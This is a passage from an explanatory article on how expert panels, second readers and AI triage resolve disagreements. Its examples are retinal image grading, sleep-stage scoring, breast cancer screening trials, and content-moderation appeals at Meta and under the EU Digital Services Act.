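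For moderate or worse disease, the three models ranked in the same order whether scored against the majority vote or the consensus. Against the majority vote, the earlier model scored 0.952, the same model with larger images scored 0.978, and the new model scored 0.986. Adjudication seems to matter most when a model must detect the faint signs that graders overlook.

Some researchers save money by adjudicating only part of the test set, which brings back the problem of shared error. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with 13 graders from Thailand's screening programme. If the algorithm and the grader agreed on a photograph that specialists hadn't adjudicated, their shared grade became the reference standard. Any mistake they shared would have counted as a correct answer for both.

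### Adjudication without a meeting

Getting three specialists into one room is difficult. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested an online tool that let specialists review the disputed photographs in turn, each in their own time, until they agreed. Five panels of three specialists adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, two used the tool alone, and two used it with a rubric that directed attention to individual features of the disease.

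The online panels' grades closely matched those of the in-person panel, with weighted kappas of 0.948 and 0.943 without the rubric and 0.921 and 0.963 with it. The rubric's main benefit was that panels needed significantly fewer rounds to agree, probably because it is easier to check whether a particular dot is a haemorrhage than to argue about whether the disease is mild or moderate.

The experiment had only one in-person panel, so it couldn't show how closely two such panels would have agreed. The kappas also cover all 499 photographs, including easy ones, so agreement on the contested photographs may have been lower.

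Radiologists have used a similar process. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, the system hid readers' identities from one another and limited discussion to two rounds, with up to three more for one of the panels. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements, so a reference standard built this way can still contain majority-vote labels for the cases that discussion didn't resolve.

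The written arguments may be useful after the panel has finished. Schaekermann's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, describes an experiment in which reading specialists' discussions significantly improved ten medical generalists' diagnoses of difficult cases.

### Why sleep experts disagree

Experts disagree far more often about sleep recordings. Technologists divide a night's recording into 30-second segments and label each as wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. They rely heavily on the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Two experts typically agree on about 83% of segments.

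In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, a small study by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, three certified technologists scored 1,920 segments and disagreed on 29% of them. They met to discuss 30 of the disputes and reached unanimous agreement on all 30, although they could have declared any of them irresolvable. The majority vote predicted their decisions poorly, with a kappa of 0.54, and one technologist's original labels matched the final ones barely better than chance.

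The two causes that came up most often in these discussions were segments that contained more than one stage and screens set to different scales, which made the same wave look bigger to one technologist than to another. Three of the 30 disputes were resolved once the panel had settled an earlier segment nearby, so reviewers could save time by looking for the dispute that led to the others.

*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes a later, larger study. In preliminary meetings, jokes about colleagues' grading styles had distracted the experts, and dominant personalities had swayed the group. The researchers therefore moved the discussion online and hid everyone's identity. They divided 36 sleep professionals into panels of three, and each panel scored one patient's night of sleep. The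 experts then reviewed their disagreements in turn and had to cite at least one scoring rule for each decision.

The panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%), and 1,667 of those disputes (37%) remained after three rounds. In the smaller study, panels reached agreement on all 30 cases. The difference could have many causes, including how the researchers picked the 30. People may also find it easier to keep disagreeing when they are anonymous and not meeting in person, so some of the agreement in face-to-face panels may be due to politeness.

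The odds of an initial disagreement were about twice as high when a panel mixed more and less experienced members, and about twice as high for patients with Parkinson's disease as for healthy ones. Different filter settings on the screen raised the odds by about two thirds. But with only 12 panels and 12 patients, the study couldn't cleanly separate the effect of a panel from the effect of its patient.

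Disputes were hardest to resolve when experts disagreed about whether a particular feature was present, above all slow brain waves. Slow waves define the deepest stage of sleep, so this finding partly restates the dispute, but guideline writers can still use it to see which rule needs work.

These disputes can affect patients because doctors use the share of sleep classified as REM to assess several disorders, and adjudication changed that share by between −7.5 and +1.4 percentage points. There was no independent way to check whether the new figures were more accurate. In the smaller study, Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that the brain may take minutes to pass from one stage to another. If so, some segments have no single correct label, and any label a panel agrees on for them is a convention.

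### Predicting disagreement from the image

All of these methods need several people to label an example before anyone knows that it is contested. Raghu and colleagues trained models to predict disagreement from the photograph alone, so that a clinic could ask for a second opinion even if only one doctor, or none, had seen it. For each training photograph with at least two grades, they calculated a disagreement score:

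disagreement = 1 − Σp²

Here p is the share of doctors who chose a given grade, and Σ means adding the squares for all five grades. If three doctors out of five say "mild" and two say "moderate", the score is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. This is the chance that two grades drawn at random from that set, with replacement, will differ. Unanimous grades score 0. The team counted scores above 0.3 as high, so any disagreement among two or three doctors qualified. They also tried a score based on variance, which gives more weight to large differences between grades.

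One way to predict the disagreement score is to train a classifier to estimate how likely each grade is, then apply the formula to its estimates. The other is to train a model on the scores directly. Raghu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the classifier overestimates disagreement and direct prediction is right on average.

The proof depends on doctors having information that the model lacks, such as a patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but because of their histories, every doctor grades the first as mild and the second as moderate. The doctors agree about each patient, so both have a true score of 0. A classifier trained on the grades gets the same photograph with two different grades and estimates a 50% chance of each, which gives a score of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. A model trained on the scores gets 0 both times and correctly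 predicts 0.

In general, the classifier averages the grades of patients who look alike and then scores the average. Direct prediction scores each patient and then averages the scores:

classifier = U(average of p), direct prediction = average of U(p)

U is the disagreement formula, and the averages cover all patients with the same photograph. Because U is concave (it curves downwards), the score of an average is never lower than the average of the scores, by Jensen's inequality. For this formula, the gap equals the variance of p among those patients, summed over the grades. In the example, the probability of "mild" is 1 for one patient and 0 for the other, so its variance is 0.25. "Moderate" adds another 0.25, and the total matches the classifier's error of 0.5.

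Raghu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two overlapping bell curves (Gaussian distributions), centred on −1 and +1. Each data point is a number drawn from one of the curves, and the raters must say which. They see the whole number, but the model receives only its size, without the plus or minus sign. The raters are split on numbers near zero but nearly all agree on numbers far from zero, because there the sign shows which curve the number came from.

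| Size of the number | True disagreement | Direct prediction | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Without the sign, the classifier cannot identify which curve a number came from, so it always predicts maximum disagreement. A model that predicts disagreement directly only has to learn that raters agree more about larger numbers.

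The advantage was smaller on real retinal photographs. Direct prediction identified high-disagreement cases with an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.734 for an ordinary classifier and 0.766 for an improved one. With the variance score, the best direct model reached 0.748 and both classifiers reached 0.706.

Hidden information may not be the only reason direct prediction works better. The team also blurred ordinary pictures and assigned noisier labels to the blurrier ones. Here the raters had no information that the model lacked, so the theorem didn't apply. Direct prediction still scored higher, by 0.880 to 0.758 on pictures of house numbers and by 0.853 to 0.791 on pictures of objects.

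Whether a more careful diagnosis would overturn the doctors' grade matters more to a clinic than whether the doctors disagree with one another. Raghu and colleagues tested whether models could predict this, using a small set of photographs that typically had more than ten individual grades each and a consensus grade from three doctors who had discussed the case. The best direct model predicted whether the majority grade would differ from the consensus with an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.790 for the best classifier. When the majority saw no disease, the AUCs were 0.846 and 0.813. Every direct model beat every classifier on every version of the test, usually by a few hundredths at most.

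The team also ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades fell from the consensus. The direct models' rankings were about as accurate as rankings based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers' were about as accurate as those based on four. Using the models saves a lot of money if the alternative is to pay five doctors to find out which cases are hard, although some of the saving is spent on training, which needs many photographs with more than one grade.

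A model that predicts disagreement from the photograph rather than the votes can flag a case even if the first few doctors happened to agree on it. However, it learns from doctors' past disagreements, so it can't learn to flag a sign that they always overlook. It also doesn't determine who should handle the case. Methods known as learning to defer try to automate that decision.

### Adjudicated standards in 2026

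The image models that Krause and colleagues and Raghu and colleagues built between 2017 and 2019 are now old. Researchers still use adjudication, now to test language models on medical records, but they use the word for quite different procedures.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), pairs of senior specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each case, because no single test could diagnose such a wide range of conditions. They did so before reviewing the ward's diagnosis or scoring a model's, so neither should have influenced their own.

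In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), researchers sampled 20 disagreements between an AI model and non-expert staff for each of eight items in stroke patients' records. Two senior physicians and four medical students reviewed these cases independently, without discussion, and a vote weighted by expertise decided each label.

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists independently answered the same 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed on 65.2%. A senior haematologist arbitrated the rest, keeping 28.6% of the 500 questions and excluding 6.2%. About three quarters of the disagreements he kept were between interchangeable answers or made no clinical difference, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. A trigger for review that ignored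 differences in wording would have saved much of his time.

The same haematologist had drafted the questions, and nobody reviewed his decisions on the disputed answers. He later examined all 115 cases in which the team's AI system differed from the reference standard. In 39 of them, he judged both answers defensible. In another 11, the system was right and the reference standard was wrong. He found those 11 errors only because the system's answers differed from the reference standard, and the study did not similarly check the answers on which the two matched.

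## Second readings of mammograms

Breast screening provides outside evidence for checking radiologists' decisions, which the retina specialists lacked when they adjudicated photographs. If radiologists see something suspicious on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), they recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer. If they overlook a tumour, it often grows until she notices it or the next screening finds it. A cancer found between two screenings is called an interval cancer, and researchers can use cancer registry records to match it with each radiologist's original assessment.

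The check is imperfect because a tumour may start growing after the screening or appear somewhere other than the spot that worried the radiologists. But it makes breast screening one of the few fields where researchers can count how often an escalated decision was wrong.

### Two readers and a meeting

BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists read each one independently and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If both give only 1s, the result is negative. If either gives a 2 ("probably benign") or higher, the mammogram goes to a consensus meeting, where the two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman. They consult a third if they can't agree.

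Some other countries use arbitration, in which one or more further readers may make the decision. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* suggests how much this helps, using 257,671 Danish mammograms. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, while double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%. Both cleared roughly 98% of healthy women.

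### What a fixed rule would have done

Two readers who disagree have no majority, so a programme that skipped the meeting would have to recall a woman either when both readers flagged her mammogram or when at least one did. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts needed to compare these rules. The study followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screening. Both radiologists flagged 14,204 of the mammograms, and only one of the two flagged another 35,818.

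| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers must flag | 14,204 (2.9%) | 2,327 | 16% |
| The meeting decides (what happened) | 19,780 (4.1%) | 3,024 | 15% |
| One reader works alone (average of the two) | 32,113 (6.6%) | 2,676 | 8% |
| Either reader's flag is enough | 50,022 (10.3%) | 3,024 | 6% |

For the three hypothetical rules, the cancer counts are minimums, because the meetings dismissed some women whom these rules would have recalled.

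For 697 of the cancers, or 23%, only one of the two readers had flagged the mammogram. A programme that required two flags would have missed them. Finding them through the meetings meant recalling 5,576 more women than that rule would have, or eight extra recalls per extra cancer. Recalling every flagged woman would have added another 30,242 recalls. Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 394 of those women, before or at the next screening. Even if immediate recall had caught all 394 cancers, which is unlikely, each would have taken 77 recalls to find.

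The meetings therefore provided most of the benefit of the more cautious rule with far fewer false alarms, but about 51 split readings had to be discussed for each cancer found among them.

The table probably exaggerates how many women the rules without a meeting would recall, because readers flag more freely when they know that someone will review the flag. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied two London centres with different policies. One sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every mammogram that either reader had flagged. At least one reader flagged 6.4% of the healthy women at the first centre and 11.2% at the second. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.6% and 3.4% of healthy women.

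In Norway, the invasive tumours that only one reader had flagged were smaller than those flagged by both, with a median diameter of 11 mm compared with 14 mm, and had spread to the lymph nodes less often. A quarter of the cancers flagged by only one reader were in situ, meaning they hadn't grown into the surrounding tissue, compared with 16% of those flagged by both. The purpose of screening is to find cancers early, but some in situ cancers would never have harmed the patient, so the figure of 697 may overstate the benefit of a second opinion.

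An older British audit found a similar amount of work per cancer. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reviewed 5,635 disagreements that a third reader had settled in and around Coventry. The third readers recalled 27% of the women, and 128 had cancer, or one for every 44 arbitrations. But these cancers made up 3.6% of the service's total, far below Norway's 23%.

Differences in procedure may explain part of that gap. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Breast screening reporting and arbitration*, surveyed practices at 49 British screening units and recommended that the second reader work without seeing the first reader's opinion. They reasoned that this gives the best picture of each reader's performance. It should also preserve the disagreements that trigger arbitration, since a second reader who can see a colleague's opinion may go along with a mistake.

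### Cancers that the meetings dismissed

Among women whose readers disagreed, the Norwegian meetings recalled 697 who turned out to have cancer and dismissed 97 whose cancer appeared before the next screening. The next screening found cancer in another 243 of the dismissed women, though some of those tumours may have been new.

Among all the women whom the meetings dismissed, including those whom both readers had flagged, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high as among women whom neither reader had flagged. The odds of a cancer at the next screening were 2.8 times as high. The absolute risk of an interval cancer was still small, at about 3.9 in every 1,000 dismissed women, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 women whom neither reader had flagged.

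So the meetings were right to send most of these women home, but the original suspicion was still informative. The programme recorded the same negative result whether one radiologist had been suspicious or neither had. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening the dismissed women again after one year instead of two. This would use the disagreement without recalling anyone immediately, though it would add work for radiologists and probably cause more false alarms.

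A Swiss programme had a similar pattern. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists had discussed 26.1% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers at a consensus meeting, compared with about 10% of mammograms normally. In 13.5% of the interval cancer cases, further examinations had not found the disease.

### Cancers that both readers passed

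Better decisions at the Norwegian meetings could have caught at most 117 of the 911 interval cancers. Another 59 of the women had been recalled after these meetings, but the follow-up examinations found nothing. In the other 735 cases (81%), both readers had given the mammogram a 1, so they had no disagreement to discuss.

In many of those 735 cases, the tumour was invisible or didn't exist yet, so the result was not a mistake. When the Swiss radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms, they found nothing abnormal in 68.9% of cases and classed the other 31.1% as potentially missed. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers had been visible. If 20–31% of the 735 cancers were visible, both Norwegian readers overlooked roughly 150 to 230 of them. This estimate may be too high, since a radiologist who knows that a woman developed cancer will find signs of it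 more easily.

The Norwegian counts also show how many cancers both readers would have missed if their errors were independent:

missed by both = (found only by reader A × found only by reader B) ÷ found by both

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many animals they missed in two rounds of trapping. If the 697 cancers flagged by only one reader were split evenly between the two readers, the estimate is 348.5 × 348.5 ÷ 2,327, or about 52. An uneven split would lower it. Including the interval cancers that the meetings dismissed raises it to about 67.

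The rough estimate of 150 to 230 is two to four times as high. The obvious explanation is that faint tumours are hard for everyone to see, so readers tend to miss the same ones.

### Choosing the second reading by AI score

Reading every mammogram twice is also a labour-intensive way to find disagreements, since the two readers agree on more than 90% of mammograms. A programme could instead decide beforehand which mammograms need a second reader. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this in Sweden by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

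Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the mammogram without them. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the flag was obviously a false alarm. In both groups, second readers could see the first reader's opinion, and radiologists could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

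An early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how well the score separated them:

| AI score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The system failed to score the other 306 mammograms, which received standard double reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the results on interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

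| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI-supported screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI support didn't raise the rate by more than 20%.

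The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until a later screening, or might never have caused harm. The extra cancers included 53 invasive and 23 in situ cancers. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. If AI support mainly finds cancers earlier, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers.

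The routing rule can't easily explain the extra cancers found, because it only removed second readings. The scores and marks are more likely causes, since they changed what radiologists looked at and how suspicious they were. MASAI had no group that used the routing without the marks, so it can't separate their effects. But the reduction in work clearly came from the routing.

The AI score has an advantage over disagreement for finding shared errors because it doesn't depend on either radiologist noticing anything. In Norway, at least one reader flagged 10.3% of all mammograms, but those included only 19% of the later interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which the same version of Transpara gave 45% of interval cancers its top score, which it was set up to give to only about a tenth of mammograms. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether the software can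 flag what people miss, but it would be unfair as a contest between people and software because interval cancers are by definition cases where radiologists failed.

The AI misses cancers too. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes 46 interval cancers from screening with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional type of mammogram. An AI model gave 17 of them the top score and 19 a score of 7 or below. Radiologists who re-examined those 19 judged that 12 had shown no sign of cancer, so any trigger based on the image would have been unlikely to flag them.

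### When the AI and the radiologist disagree

AI can also replace one of the two readers, with cases going to arbitration when the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's system with 115,973 British mammograms, found that the AI flagged 25% of interval cancers. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI increased cancer detection by 17.7%.

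Warren and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, tested the same version of the system with human arbitrators, and most of the benefit disappeared. They used the records of 45,602 women, and 22 readers working in pairs decided every case that needed arbitration. The mammograms included those of 371 women whose cancer had appeared between screenings or at the next one, three years later.

| | Later cancers flagged by either reader | Still recalled after arbitration |
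|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists or other human readers | 51 of 371 | 21 of 371 |
| One human reader and the AI | 124 of 371 | 31 of 371 |

Overall, the cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, which is not a significant difference.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, including 13 whose cancer the original screening had found. But they correctly overruled it on 2,307 healthy women, about 25 for every mistake. Their doubts about the 93 were often reasonable. Of the 84 cases in which researchers knew where the cancer was, the AI had marked only harmless areas in 36. In another 20, it had marked both the cancer and harmless areas. The arbitrators could also look at earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. A spot that hasn't changed in three years looks less alarming.

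The human readers did half as many initial readings, but arbitrations rose by 53% overall and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. If an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time still fell by 40%.

Radiologists may also trust a colleague's suspicion more than the software's. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, an AI read each mammogram alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high enough AI score sent a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that radiologists at these meetings recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist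 had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI.

That contrast alone doesn't prove that the meetings were too sceptical, because a high share of the AI's recalled cases would also turn out to be cancer if the meetings recalled only the most alarming ones. But multiplying the two percentages gives about one cancer for every 100 cases that the AI flagged and one for every 200 that a radiologist flagged, so the AI's cases yielded more cancers per discussion even though the meetings recalled far fewer of those cases. The trial's researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, suggested that this behaviour may lead studies to underestimate AI's potential benefit.

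These differences in procedure make it hard to give one figure for what AI adds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, calculated a 13% average increase in detection across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advised against using that average because the studies addressed different questions.

AI can also provide an extra check after the usual readings. In the British GEMINI study, which *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reported in March 2026, the AI sent 1,345 additional cases to senior readers. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers, one for every 122 cases reviewed. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, the AI flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11 cancers.

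## Appeals and escalation in content moderation

When a social media company wrongly removes a post, the author often notices and can appeal, even if every reviewer agreed on the removal. Social media companies keep no record of their mistakes equivalent to the cancer registries where screening programmes later find some of the tumours that every radiologist missed.

In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the picture's blurred nipples met the site's rules. The complaint went to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between social networks and their users. It disagreed with the removal and recommended showing the photo to adults only, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, restored the photo in March 2026. A disputed post can go through several layers of review inside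 Meta before it reaches an outside body.

### From the software to the escalations team

Software makes most of the first decisions. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025, and automated systems made 81% of these removals. Some systems look for near-identical copies of material Meta has already banned. Others are classifiers, which estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. They may leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Posts that are spreading quickly or could cause serious harm get priority.

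A reviewer decides whether a post breaks a rule and, if so, records which one. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes a system called Dynamic Multi Review, which sends some cases to further reviewers until a majority agrees on the decision. Apple's voice assistant project used a similar rule, but Meta also varies the number of reviews according to how many people have seen the post and how much harm it could do.

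Another system, cross-check, gives some posts extra review before Meta removes them. It has two routes:

- **General Secondary Review** is open in principle to any user. Software ranks flagged posts by the risk of a wrong removal, using factors such as the sensitivity of the topic, the likely audience and the probability of a mistake.
- **Sensitive Entity Secondary Review** covers accounts on a list, including politicians, publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. The list had about 660,000 entries in October 2021. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add a name.

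If software or a reviewer flags a post from a listed account, a regional team usually checks it first. If that team thinks the post is acceptable, the review normally ends there and the post stays up. If it thinks the post breaks the rules, the escalations team checks again and must agree before the post is removed. Company leaders occasionally get involved at this stage.

Keeping flagged posts online until further review protects legitimate posts but leaves some harmful ones up for longer. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, notes that Meta does this for listed users but immediately removes most other people's flagged posts.

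Meta's cross-check system selects posts for additional review based on how serious a mistake would probably be, even if earlier reviewers agreed, so it can catch errors they shared. However, Meta designed it to prevent wrongful removals, and it does nothing about harmful posts that nobody flagged.

### Requiring reviewers to agree

In January 2025, Meta announced that several reviewers would have to agree before it removed some kinds of content. It had also begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting on them.

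Requiring reviewers to agree before removing a post reduces wrongful removals but leaves more violations up. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts and correctly flags 80% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. If two reviewers must agree, they remove only 1% of harmless posts but also only 64% of harmful ones. Requiring two flags in Norwegian breast screening would likewise have led to more missed cancers. If both reviewers misunderstand a rule in the same way, requiring agreement won't prevent the resulting wrongful removals.

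Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the company's enforcement precision, a measure of how often enforcement actions are correct, at around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures can't show how much the January 2025 changes helped, because Meta first released global precision data later that year, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta reported fewer mistakes in the United States during 2025, but it had also changed how it used automated systems.

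The precision figures also depend on the people or models that check the decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an example from a different measure, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram, which appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which had altered how they labelled the samples.

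AI models are taking over more of this work. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would rely less on outside contractors to review content. It reported that early versions of its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human moderation.

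Better accuracy on average doesn't guarantee a useful second opinion, because language models often make the same mistakes, as the models in Kohli's panel did. If one model removes a post and a similar model checks the removal, their agreement may be weak evidence that the removal was right. Meta's announcement doesn't give a figure for how often its models make the same errors. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, four co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) called for regular audits of how the models perform in use and for Meta to publish its test results.

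### The Oversight Board

If Meta rejects a user's appeal, the user may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to provide independent review. The Board began work in 2020, and its members include academics and media veterans. It chooses which cases to hear and decides whether Meta followed its own rules, values and human rights commitments.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three types of case decision. Standard decisions examine a case in depth, and expedited decisions deal with urgent ones. Summary decisions cover posts on which the prospect of outside scrutiny led Meta to reverse its decision after the Board had selected the case. Meta must implement the Board's ruling on the post in all three types.

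The Board's advice on the rules themselves is not binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. This limits how much one successful appeal can help other users. If a badly worded rule caused the mistake, Meta can restore the post and leave the rule unchanged.

Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. In its annual report for 2024, the Oversight Board counted 74% of 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress or describing something Meta says it already does. Both figures combine finished work with promises, but an appendix Meta published for the second half of 2025 separates the two. Of the 43 policy recommendations it lists, 6 were complete, 34 were in progress and 3 were long-term projects. The appendix covers only 89 recommendations, probably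 because Meta had closed many of the others earlier, so these numbers understate how much it has done since 2021.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a decision by Meta to disable an account. Its *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) upheld a permanent ban on an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist, but raised concerns about due process. The Board had received more than 750 public comments. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* quotes the Board's observation that many commenters thought no human had looked at their case, even on appeal. The commenters chose to write in and couldn't see what happened inside Meta, so their comments don't show how often cases go without human review. Meta had said in March that people would continue to play a key role in such appeals.

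In its full ruling, the Oversight Board (2026) urged social media companies to let users explain their appeals in writing and to prioritize human review of borderline cases. Written reasons could matter because when users appeal by pressing a button, the next reviewer learns only that somebody disagrees. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, that information alone made no detectable difference to crowd workers' accuracy.

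### Complaints under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two ways to challenge a platform's decision without going to court. Under Article 20, platforms must run a free internal complaints system, and they can't decide complaints by automation alone. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified independent body. People who reported a post that the platform left up can use both routes.

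Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removed content in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restored about 786,000 items (35%). People whose reports it had rejected made another 1.94 million complaints about posts and other unpaid content, which led to 190,000 removals (10%). Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users across all platforms had appealed 165 million decisions internally since the law took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta hasn't given users a legally compliant way to challenge its decisions.

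Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without seeing it.

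Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. The Centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send only the user's profile description.

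Users can submit disputes to the Centre for free. The DSA allows dispute bodies to charge users no more than a nominal fee, so platforms pay most of the cost, but the Centre's report contains no figure for what they pay. The main drawback for users is the wait for a decision, which averaged 65 days. Someone whose post concerned an election or a protest may win long after the post matters.

Users who win a dispute may still get nothing, because the dispute body's decision doesn't bind the platform, although the platform must engage with the process in good faith. For the first half of 2025, Meta counted 491 decisions by dispute bodies about Facebook. Of these, 295 (60%) went against the company. Meta reported implementing the decisions in 32% of disputes, but it is unclear whether that means 32% of all 491 or only of those it lost. Meta took a median of 42.5 hours to review each decision internally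 and choose its response.

Three civil society groups had even less success. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,000 of their disputes over posts that platforms had left up, and disagreed with the platforms in 68% of them. It knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had carried out its decision. The Oversight Board can compel Meta to act, but only in the few cases it selects. Dispute bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe hear thousands of cases but have to persuade platforms to comply.

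### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

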